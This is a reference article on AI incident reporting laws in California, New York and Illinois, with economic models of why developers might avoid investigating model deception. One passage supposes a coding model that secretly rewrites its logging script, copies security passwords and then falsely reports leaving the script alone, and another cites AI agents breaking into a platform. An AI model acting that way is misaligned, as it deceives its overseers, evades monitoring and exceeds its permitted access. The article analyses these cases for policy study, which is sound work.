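# Reporting duties and AI developers' incentives to investigate model misbehavior

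## What developers must report, and when the duty begins

AI incident reporting laws require companies that build advanced AI models to notify a government agency when a model fails in certain ways. Three American states have enacted such laws for the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. The events that companies must report under all three laws include one peculiar to AI, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. This is a form of misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or uses means its developer did not intend.

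The usual argument for these laws is that developers have information about their models that governments and the public lack. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature justified incident reports as a way to get prompt warning of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety." *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a dilemma behind the act. Governments that regulate AI early may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave the public exposed. According to the report, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It lets frontier companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means of checking the companies' claims. Incident reports are one of those means, and their usefulness depends on how well a company understands its own models.

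### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to frontier developers. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which the act defines as any of the following:

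1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them or removing them, that leads to death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds.)
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

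The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger that a frontier developer's activities will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

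These thresholds leave a wide gap. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $200 million of damage to another firm's servers, but nobody is injured. On a plain reading, items 1 to 3 do not cover this. The gap was once narrower. The summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* attributes the requirement of death or bodily injury, for both stolen weights and loss of control, to then-recent amendments.

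Item 4, the deception clause, is therefore the only part of the definition that can cover a failure before anyone has come to harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also find that three of the four categories require actual harm. The clause applies only if the deception serves to subvert controls or monitoring and also shows a material increase in the risk of an event on the scale just described. Lawyers can dispute nearly every element, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the clause covered even the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

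The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out the behavior the clause describes, such as a staged scenario that gives a model the chance to switch off its own monitor. If a model conceals its actions from its developer during a test of programming skill, the exception does not apply, and the developer has to consider the rest of the clause.

This affects a developer's incentive to investigate, because it can run dedicated tests for deception without creating anything it must report as a critical safety incident. The findings that can start the reporting deadline come from ordinary use inside the company, training runs, customers' use, and tests of other abilities.

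Anyone drafting or judging such a duty should work from the statute, because short summaries often omit the deception clause or its conditions. The law firm ZwillGen defines the incidents as death, serious injury, loss of control of the model, or a material risk of any of these, and does not mention deception. A summary in the National Law Review includes deception but omits both the exception for evaluations and the requirement of increased catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards", but the statute does not require the evasion to be deliberate. It also lists evasion of control as a catastrophic risk by itself, whereas the statute requires evasion together with the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A developer that relied on ZwillGen's summary would report too little, and one that relied on the other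 two might report much that the act does not require.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties in California

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 1047, the predecessor that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed only 72 hours instead of 15 days.

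The report itself can be very short. It needs four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of the model

The list does not require the developer to hand over logs, explain the cause or describe how it found the problem. The developer may amend the report if it learns more after filing, but the act does not require it to.

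Developers and members of the public can submit reports through an online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services or the state's Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 1, 2027, the office must also publish a yearly anonymized and aggregated account of the incidents it has reviewed.

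A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under this provision. For a company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share.

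The act sets no penalty for failing to discover an incident, but a large frontier developer could be penalized indirectly. It must publish a safety framework describing how it approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", and it can be penalized for breaking that framework. But the developer writes the framework, so it decides how much it promises to look for incidents.

A second reporting duty has a similar gap, because it covers only assessments that a company has already made. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" posed by internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

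### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois adopted California's four kinds of incident, as the New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show. Both shortened the deadline to 72 hours and kept the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. Both set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, again for large frontier developers only. New York's reports go to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements by regulation. Illinois's reports go to its emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Both states require reports to contain nearly the same information as California does.

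The more important difference is what triggers the deadline. In the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish "a reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. New York legislators had to bargain for their wording because, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15 days and a duty that applied only once an incident had definitely taken place. The wording matters when a developer has strong evidence but would rather not reach a formal conclusion. That evidence is enough to trigger the deadline in New York and Illinois, while in California the developer can at least argue that it has not yet "discovered" anything. Even under the stricter wording,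 the developer must first learn the facts.

California may add to its rules. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued in September, Governor Newsom noted that he had just signed a law to certify independent organizations that review AI models for safety risks. In November, his office announced further steps toward mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

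### Discovery triggers and harm triggers

Reporting duties differ in what triggers them. Under a harm trigger, the duty begins only after injury, death or damage has occurred, while under a discovery trigger it begins when the developer itself finds the misbehavior.

A harm trigger would apply if, for example, a frontier model running the ventilation at a chemical plant stopped responding to commands from its developer and its operators, fumes built up, and a technician went to hospital. This would be loss of control that causes bodily injury, which falls under item 3. The technician, the plant's owner, the hospital and probably an insurer would know that something had gone wrong. The developer might hear of it first from one of them, and declining to investigate would not hide the injury. The developer might still avoid learning that its model was the cause, but other people would have their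 own reasons to find out.

A case under the deception clause might begin when an engineer at a frontier developer notices a four-minute gap in the activity log of a model that writes code for the company. During the gap, the model rewrote the logging script, copied passwords that would let it into the company's security systems, and restored the script. Its summary of the day's work stated that it had left the script alone. Nobody has been harmed, and nobody outside the company has reason to suspect a problem. Whether the state learns of the incident depends on how the engineer and her managers respond to the gap.

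In California's statute, the reporting period for all four kinds of incident starts with "discovering" the incident, so the statute itself does not divide them into harm triggers and discovery triggers. Items 1 to 3 are harm triggers in the sense that developers tend to learn of harm from outside the company. The deception clause is a discovery trigger because deception inside a company's own systems stays hidden until the company looks for it.

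The engineer's company has three ways to keep the duty from arising, or from appearing to arise:

- **Not looking.** It can leave the gap unexplained, or run so little monitoring that nobody would have noticed a gap at all.
- **Not recording.** The engineer can work out what happened and tell her manager in the corridor, with no ticket, no message and no written analysis. In law the company may well have discovered the incident, but an investigator would struggle to prove it.
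- **Relabeling.** The company can write everything down and call it something else, such as a logging bug or a quirk of training, so that the finding falls outside the definition. SB 53 does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and early evidence about a model's behavior often supports more than one reasonable description.

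Even at an honest company, a manager who has ten anomalies to investigate and time for three may leave the ones that could lead to a report to the state. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in duties that depend on a risk assessment, because a company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously if the law sets no minimum for it.

However, developers have their own reasons to know when a model is deceiving them, since they use these models in their own work and sell them to others. A duty that begins with discovery could still reward a developer for not looking, not recording what it finds or relabeling it. That depends on how the value of knowing compares with the total burden of reporting a finding, which includes scrutiny, delay, lawsuits, damage to its reputation and staff time.

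## Calculating whether it pays a developer not to look

A simple calculation shows how several quantities together determine whether a developer gains by investigating its own models. The calculation is original to this reference and uses invented figures, in millions of dollars, for illustration. It assumes the developer cares only about its expected costs.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a frontier developer could search a month of its internal activity logs for the kind of deception that California, New York and Illinois require it to report. Six quantities matter:

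- p, the probability that a reportable behavior exists (0.2)
- c, the cost of looking (0.5)
- d, the probability that looking finds the behavior if it exists (0.5)
- R, the reporting cost, meaning everything the developer loses by reporting a finding
- h, the probability that a behavior the developer has not found comes to light anyway, for example because it injures someone (0.1)
- H, the cost to the developer if that happens (100)

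The developer fixes whatever it finds, and the fix works and costs nothing extra. For now, it also reports whatever it finds.

A developer that does not look has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 100, or 2. A developer that looks pays 0.5 for the search. It has a 10 percent chance (0.2 × 0.5) of finding the behavior and paying R. It has another 10 percent chance of missing a behavior that exists, which adds an expected loss of 1. Its total is 1.5 + 0.1R. The difference between the two totals is the gain from looking:

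p·d·(h·H − R) − c

If the developer finds misbehavior, it avoids an expected loss of h·H, which is 10 here, but incurs a cost of R. The gain from looking is the chance of a finding times (h·H − R), minus the cost of the search.

Without a duty to report, the reporting cost R is zero and the gain from looking is +0.5, so the developer looks. If a duty raises R to 6, the gain falls to −0.1 and the developer does better by not looking. The developer breaks even when R is 5.

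The break-even point shifts when the developer has a reason for suspicion. Suppose the four-minute gap that the engineer notices in a model's activity log raises p from 0.2 to 0.8. With R at 6, the gain from looking rises from −0.1 to +1.1, so a company that would not have paid for a routine search now has good reason to investigate. With R at 12, the same evidence lowers the gain from −0.7 to −1.3. Once R exceeds h·H, looking would leave the developer worse off even if it were free, and the more the developer suspects, the more it gains from ignorance. This creates a motive for willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. The reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois weaken the motive, because the reporting deadline keeps running even if the developer declines to investigate further.

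With these figures, a reporting cost between 5 and 8.75 discourages routine searches, but a lead as strong as this one is still worth following. A cost above 8.75 also discourages following the lead.

### Changing one thing at a time

The last four rows below each start from the duty with R at 6 and change one thing. The last column gives the chance that the state learns of a behavior before it surfaces on its own.

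| Rule | Calculation | Gain from looking | Chance of an early report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.1 × (10 − 0) − 0.5 | +0.5 | none |
| Duty to report, R = 6 | 0.1 × (10 − 6) − 0.5 | −0.1 | none, because the developer does not look |
| Safe harbor cuts R to 2 | 0.1 × (10 − 2) − 0.5 | +0.3 | 10% |
| Outside observers raise h to 0.15 | 0.1 × (15 − 6) − 0.5 | +0.4 | 10% |
| Expected penalty of 0.6 for not looking | −0.1 + 0.6 | +0.5 | 10% |
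| Harm trigger | 0.1 × 0.1 × (100 + 6) − 0.5 | +0.56 | none |

A safe harbor reduces penalties for those who find, report and correct a problem themselves. It can lower only the part of R that the state controls, such as fines, and not the part that comes from losing customers. If the state did not control half of the 6, a safe harbor could at best lower R to 3, which would give a gain of +0.2.

The result would change if outside observers were only slightly better informed, because the developer breaks even at h = 0.11. The penalty for not looking could also be far smaller than 0.6, since anything above 0.1 is enough. This is equivalent to slightly more than a 10 percent chance of paying the $1 million maximum for a first failure to report.

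A harm trigger gives the developer a stronger reason to look than any other option, including no duty, because finding and fixing the behavior now avoids the report as well as the damage. It also halves the chance that the behavior surfaces, from 2 percent to 1 percent. But the state learns nothing from the findings that the developer fixes in time, which are the ones that might warn other developers. The later comparison of triggers covers whether the benefits justify this loss of information.

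Under a discovery trigger, a developer will usually also have to report a behavior that surfaces, and the basic formula includes the cost of that report in H. If R is instead added to H, as in the harm-trigger row, the gain under the duty at R = 6 is −0.04 instead of −0.1, so the developer still does not look. The break-even reporting cost rises to about 5.6.

The calculation also assumes that everything the search turns up is reportable, but in practice much of it will not be. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI systems, finds that nearly every incident it covers appears to fall outside California's definition, though it leaves the legal question to a separate analysis. If only one dangerous behavior in ten were reportable, the average reporting cost per finding would drop from 6 to 0.6, and the gain from looking would be +0.44. A narrow definition therefore does little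 to discourage looking, but it also cuts the chance of an early report from 10 percent to 1 percent.

### Finding and hiding

A developer that finds misbehavior can fix it and tell nobody. Hiding the finding has an expected cost of g·S, where g is the chance of exposure and S is everything the developer loses if exposed. A developer that cares only about cost hides the finding whenever g·S is less than R, the cost of reporting it.

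Suppose g is 0.2 and S is 5, so that hiding costs 1 on average. With R at 6, the developer looks, because its gain is 0.1 × (10 − 1) − 0.5, or +0.4, and it hides what it finds. Suppose the state then raises S to 50. Hiding now costs 10 on average and reporting costs 6, so a developer that found something would report it. But the developer foresees this, and its gain from looking falls back to −0.1, so it does not look and does not learn about the behavior.

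The concealing developer is the better of the two for the people the model might injure, because it fixes what it finds, but the worse for anyone who needs to learn from the case, including other developers whose models may have the same fault.

The state gets early reports only if the cost of reporting, R, is below both the cost of hiding, g·S, and the break-even point of 5. A safe harbor that cuts R to 2 is not enough if hiding costs only 1. A penalty for not looking is not enough either, because the developer would run the search and then keep quiet. Either measure needs a penalty for concealment large enough to make reporting cheaper than hiding.

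The fines in the three state laws are a small part of that penalty. Even if exposure were certain, a first fine of $1 million would not outweigh a reporting cost of 6. Most of S would have to come from lost customers, lawsuits or staff leaving. The developer can also reduce g by writing less down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that, where the law does not require documentation, developers have "a perverse incentive to intentionally suppress documentation of dangers". Employees who are willing to come forward raise g again.

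### Disclosure duties and the incentive to learn

Economists have analyzed the same problem more carefully, mostly for consumer products. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) compared legally requiring firms to disclose what they know about their products' risks with letting them choose whether to disclose it.

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, each firm makes a different product and does not know at first how much harm the product will cause. The firm can find out by paying for tests, which cost some firms more than others. Buyers know how risky products are on average, but they cannot tell whether a particular firm has run tests. A firm that has a result can prove it to buyers. The state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, so it can at least sometimes discover whether a firm is withholding information. Polinsky and Shavell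 exclude regulation of testing itself because the state cannot observe what testing costs each firm. They note that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable.

The analysis begins with firms that are not liable for harm. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests has to publish the result, good or bad, and buyers adjust what they will pay. If a firm is silent, buyers conclude that it has not tested and treat its product as average. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. Buyers then rate silent firms' products as worse than average, but not as the worst possible, because some silent firms never tested.

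Testing is therefore worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure. A firm with a bad result can stay silent, and because buyers can't distinguish it from an untested firm, it sells at a higher price than it would if they knew the result. Untested firms get a lower price because buyers suspect they may be concealing bad results, which gives them a further reason to test. Voluntary disclosure thus leads firms to learn more, but mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know. Polinsky and Shavell show that society may be better or worse off under voluntary disclosure.

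However, the advantage they find for voluntary disclosure comes from good news. Some firms that would not have tested under a mandatory rule discover that their products are safe and say so, and more people buy them. This does not help a state that wants early warning of deceptive AI models, because firms with bad results still keep quiet.

In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, testing also keeps some value under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a more suitable price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Firms test too little, but they never have a reason to avoid a free test. In the calculation above, a developer can have such a reason, because R includes scrutiny, delay and staff time, which Polinsky and Shavell leave out, and because the developer gets no reward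 for a favorable finding. How much a reporting duty discourages investigation depends heavily on these added burdens.

Strict liability changes the results, but negligence does not. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law demands. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set that standard correctly and that firms choose their level of care before they learn how dangerous the product is. Under these assumptions, firms meet the standard and pay nothing, so buyers bear the harm and the results are the same as without liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about risk, so mandatory disclosure makes no difference. The firm still has a reason to test, because it needs to know its future liability when it sets a price.

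Full compensation is a strong assumption. Daughety and Reinganum drop it in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* because injured people pay their own legal costs and may have trouble proving what caused the injury, so buyers still care about safety. In their analysis, a disclosure duty can help when firms bear little liability, but it does harm when firms bear a lot, because safer firms would otherwise have shown their safety by charging less. However, the firms in this analysis know from the start how safe their products are, so it does not show whether a firm would choose to find out.

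Shavell had earlier taken a more favorable view of mandatory disclosure. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concluded that sellers who may keep silent have too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring them to disclose it is socially desirable. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2006), the working version of the later paper, attributes the disagreement to the 1994 assumption that sellers capture the whole benefit of a sale, which gives them the right incentive to investigate even under a duty to disclose. An AI developer is unlikely to capture the whole benefit of discovering that its model deceives people, since much of that benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have been harmed and to competitors who learn of the fault.

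### When silence is bad news

How much a firm gains by keeping quiet depends on what others infer from its silence. In an invented example in the spirit of Polinsky and Shavell, 100 firms sell products whose harms are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of the firms have tested their products. Firms that find harm below about 5.9 publish their results. About 21 firms find greater harm and stay silent, as do the 50 that never tested. The dividing line falls at about 5.9 because that is the average harm in the silent group. A firm that knows its product causes harm of 9 therefore sells it as though the figure were about 5.9.

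If 90 of the 100 firms have tested, the dividing line rises to about 7.6. If all have tested, and buyers know it, the line rises to 10 and concealment stops working. The safest of the silent firms publishes so that buyers won't judge it by the group's average. That makes the rest look worse, so the next safest publishes too, until none stays silent. Economists call this unraveling, and Polinsky and Shavell credit Sanford Grossman's 1981 analysis of product quality with describing it. Unraveling breaks down in Polinsky and Shavell's setting because buyers can't tell firms that are hiding bad results from firms that never tested.

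In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite studied the case where testing is free. According to Polinsky and Shavell's working version, firms in this case test because it costs them nothing, and they then disclose everything, even when the law does not require it. Buyers would be suspicious of a firm that stayed silent, since it could not plausibly claim ignorance of something it could have learned for free. Under Matthews and Postlewaite's assumptions, however, the information could leave consumers worse off.

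A mandatory disclosure rule lets silent firms credibly claim again that they have found nothing. If the law punishes concealment and people trust it to work, they will assume a silent firm has found nothing. In the words of the working version, silence under mandatory disclosure "does not result in a negative inference about risk". A duty to report that begins only when a firm discovers a risk can therefore remove a pressure to test that existed before the law.

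Research on stock markets has reached a similar conclusion. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) found that when firms risk lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news, they announce less good news. Marinovic and Varas also argue that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors. Investors may reasonably read silence as good news if managers know how the business is doing, but that reading is a mistake when an AI developer is silent because it has not looked for misbehavior.

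Outsiders can infer little when an AI developer files no incident report, because California keeps the reports confidential and customers cannot see which developers have filed one. Anyone outside the state government would have to base their suspicions on what developers choose to publish. *Deviant Machines* uses a criminology term, the "dark figure", for the misbehavior missing from such a voluntary public record. It recommends that a reporting system count the cases developers contained as well as the failures. To interpret a low count, the state would also need to know how much each developer had looked for misbehavior.

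### Liability and the incentive to learn

The cost of a behavior that surfaces, H, depends partly on liability law. At R = 6, the developer in the calculation would look if H were a little above 110 instead of 100. If liability doubled H to 200, the gain from looking would be +0.9.

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when liability leads people to find out about the dangers they create. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize his answer as being that strict liability leads people to investigate as much as they should and to take the right amount of care. The calculation above shows why. If H is the whole harm, a developer with no duty to report gains exactly as much from looking as society does. A developer that pays for only half of the harm will skip some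 searches that would have been worth making.

For negligence, Shavell's answer depends on whether a court asks only how much care the defendant took or also whether the defendant should have found out about the danger. In a companion analysis, also from 1992, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even lead people to investigate too much, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability. So liability can correct a developer's reluctance to look, but a drafter cannot assume that every form of it will.

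Insurance can also discourage investigation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider people and companies that dislike risk and do not know whether their activity is dangerous or fairly safe. Until they find out, they can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. Once they do, the price of precautions and insurance depends on what they learned. Finding out could therefore raise or lower their costs, and because they dislike risk, they may prefer not to know, even when the information is free. Insurers can restore some of the incentive to find out by raising premiums for customers with a bad record.

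Liability can also make a finding risky to have. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, reports that companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers as a way to limit liability, and bury investigation results that could be evidence of negligence instead of using them to prevent the next accident. The proposal cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts that the problem will be at least as bad with AI.

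*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that California's reporting law penalizes failure to report but "creates no new liability for harms caused by AI", so the law does not raise H by making developers pay for more harm. The paper proposes that a developer that keeps its methods closed should be held responsible for every reported effect of its model unless it can show that the model was not the cause. A developer that registered its training practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognized standard. The burden of proof would matter when behavior is hard to trace, because a closed developer that did not know the cause would have to pay for the harm.

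Liability cannot cost a company more than it has, but the harm from the catastrophes that motivate the deception clause has no upper limit. For the worst outcomes, H therefore stops rising long before the harm does, and a developer that weighs only its own losses will undervalue a search that might prevent those outcomes.

### Companies that police their own staff

Corporate crime is a close parallel because a company's investigation of its employees can produce the evidence that convicts the company. Arlen (1994) named the problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997) restate it in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. They consider a company that is strictly liable for its employees' wrongdoing. Monitoring lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some employees, but it also raises them by making the government more likely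 to learn of the wrongs that still occur.

In their example, five employees commit wrongs if the company does not monitor, and the government detects each with a probability of one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. If the company monitors, only three employees commit wrongs, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, so it expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company will not monitor however large the fine is, and a larger fine makes monitoring even less attractive.

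Even where monitoring lowers a company's fines, it may not lower them enough to match the harm it prevents. In a variant, monitoring reduces the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the probability of detection to one in three. The company prevents three wrongs but saves only a third of a fine. Economists usually prescribe a fine equal to the harm from one wrong divided by the probability of detection. With that fine, the company gains the value of preventing one wrong, while society gains the value of preventing three. The fine would have to be three times as large to close the gap, but Arlen and Kraakman warn that a fine above the usual level would push companies into excessive precautions and reduce useful business.

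A legal duty to monitor can exempt companies that monitor properly from liability for what they find, so that monitoring cannot add to their fines. Arlen and Kraakman prefer high penalties, reduced for companies that monitor, investigate and report, to complete immunity. Companies that did all three would still pay an amount based on the harm, so that dangerous businesses bear their own costs.

A duty to monitor is difficult to apply because someone has to decide what proper monitoring is. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to find this easier for equipment such as tape recorders than for human effort, and hardest where an industry has no standard technology. AI developers use both kinds of monitoring. A court could easily check whether a company kept its activity logs, but not whether its engineers thought hard enough about a strange entry. Still, Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly specified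 duty will produce some policing, while strict liability may produce none.

The parallel with AI is imperfect because an employee who fears dismissal may behave better under observation, while an AI model has no job to lose. Monitoring an AI model is useful mainly because the developer can repair the misbehavior it finds. A developer that cannot reliably do so gains less from looking than the calculation assumes, and still incurs R.

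### Assumptions that fit AI developers badly

The most important mismatch is that the calculation gives a search no use except to find reportable behavior, which understates the developer's reason to look. Developers also test their models to improve them, and a model that deceives its developer is a poor tool for writing that developer's code. If such benefits were worth 0.3, the net cost of the search would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the gain under a duty with R at 6 would be +0.2. If they covered the whole cost of the search, the developer would look at any reporting cost below 10. The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model have less to gain from looking, because they choose their level of care before they learn the risk and cannot use a bad result to improve the product.

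Another difference from the economic literature weakens a developer's incentive to investigate. In that literature, the people at risk are mostly the buyers, and a firm that loses their confidence loses sales. The catastrophes covered by the state laws would mostly injure people who never bought anything from the developer. Customers may care about these dangers, but the price they pay for a coding assistant probably doesn't fully reflect them.

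Polinsky and Shavell also assume that each firm sells a different product, so one firm's result has no effect on the others. AI developers use similar methods, so a report of deception in one model may cast doubt on the rest. Competitors then share some of the reputational damage, which lowers R for the developer that reports. This spillover may also lead a developer to wait for someone else to pay for the search.

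Finally, a developer decides how to look as well as whether to, so it largely sets d. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who choose both which test to run and whether to disclose the result. They found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could get better information from it by raising the certification standard.

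The same freedom could make a penalty for not looking ineffective. Suppose a developer can satisfy the law with a token search that costs 0.05 and finds a reportable behavior only one time in twenty. Counting the avoided penalty of 0.6, the developer gains 0.59 from the token search and 0.5 from the real one. It will choose the token search, and the chance of an early report will fall from 10 percent to 1 percent.

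## Checking the calculation against experiments and other industries

According to the calculation, a developer will turn down even a free search if reporting a finding would hurt it more than leaving the behavior undiscovered. Laboratory experiments can test part of this prediction because experimenters can record who declines to look. In other industries, there are well-documented cases of companies that found a danger and did not report it, but much less direct evidence of companies that chose not to look.

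### Experiments on willful ignorance

In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang published what became the standard experiment on whether people avoid knowledge that would oblige them to act. One participant chooses between option A, which pays the chooser $6, and option B, which pays $5. In one version of the game, A gives a second participant, who has no say, $1 and B gives them $5, so the two people's interests conflict. In the other version, the second participant's amounts are swapped, so A is better for both. The chooser knows that the two versions are equally likely and can click a button to find out for free which one applies.

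When choosers knew from the start that their interests conflicted with the other person's, 74 percent gave up the extra dollar. When they had to click to find out, only 37 percent of those in the conflict version gave it up, according to *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra 2009). Everyone in that version who did not click took the $6. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua 2025) puts the share of choosers who stayed ignorant at 44 percent. Apparently, many people who would have been generous if they had known about the conflict preferred not to find out.

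Larson and Capra suspected that some participants had merely avoided the effort of clicking, or felt less to blame for doing nothing. They repeated the experiment with paper folders, and choosers had to open one folder to learn the facts or another to avoid them. The researchers could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53 percent opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and the share of generous choices in the conflict version fell from 78 to 22 percent. The sample was small, with 54 students, only half of whom made decisions.

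Some participants learned that their interests conflicted and still took the extra dollar. A quarter of those who looked made this choice in the original experiment, and 60 percent did in Larson and Capra's smaller one. People who look therefore do not necessarily act on what they find.

The average result has held up well. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combines 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. Forty percent of participants avoided easily obtainable information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. Vu and colleagues interpret the evidence as consistent with people looking for an excuse to be selfish while still thinking well of themselves.

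However, the rate of avoidance ranged from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies that Grossman and Hua reviewed, and some experiments, including one with Norwegian participants, found no effect. Participants avoid information less when it is cheap or when being fair costs them little, which agrees with the calculation. They avoid it more under time pressure. Inattention may also explain a sizable part of the ignorance, so the 40 percent figure may not measure deliberate avoidance alone.

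The default also matters. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when participants had to act to see the information. It fell sharply when they had to choose either way, and fell again when they saw the information unless they declined it.

### What carries over to companies

These participants had no report to file and faced no fine. They did not want the information because it would have made the selfish choice uncomfortable. A company that reports faces mostly financial and legal consequences, which its lawyers can estimate in advance. The lawyers may advise against a search that could produce damaging evidence, or they may recommend one because, for instance, a court could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The standard experiment attaches no penalty to ignorance, so it cannot show how a company would respond to such a penalty.

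The people inside a company still have consciences and careers, and working in a group may make it easier for them to stay ignorant. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* observes that people can maintain biased beliefs much more easily when all their peers share them. A company can also fail to investigate without anyone deciding not to. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes how this happens in product design in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), drawing on a study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter. They found that design work was split among many units whose staff had reasons to get products to market. Managers could wrongly assume that somebody else had done the safety tests.

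If the effect of the starting point carries over to AI developers, an automatic search of activity logs should meet less resistance than one a manager has to order. The experiments therefore give someone drafting a reporting duty some reason to consider how a search begins, as well as the fines. They do not show how many developers would avoid looking, because a student giving up a dollar is too unlike a company facing a regulator.

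### The duty to report chemical risks

The closest legal precedent for the deception clause is section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act. It requires anyone who commercially manufactures, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They don't have to report if they know that the EPA already has adequate information. This is a discovery trigger, and section 8(e) does not itself require anyone to run tests.

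The evidence threshold is deliberately low. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that the information can be preliminary and usually arrives before anyone can establish that a risk exists. A company has to weigh how serious the effect is against how likely it is. For cancer or birth defects, the test result may be enough without separate evidence that people have been exposed. The company should not carry out an exhaustive assessment first or consider the chemical's economic benefits. This threshold is closer to the reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois than to California's "discovering".

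Even with this wording, some companies investigated but then relabeled the results instead of reporting them. While reviewing enforcement cases, EPA found companies that had obtained results on serious health effects and wrongly discounted them after weighing them against other evidence. The agency warned companies not to dismiss birth defects in animals because the mothers had also suffered toxic effects, or tumors because they believed nobody was exposed to a chemical still in development.

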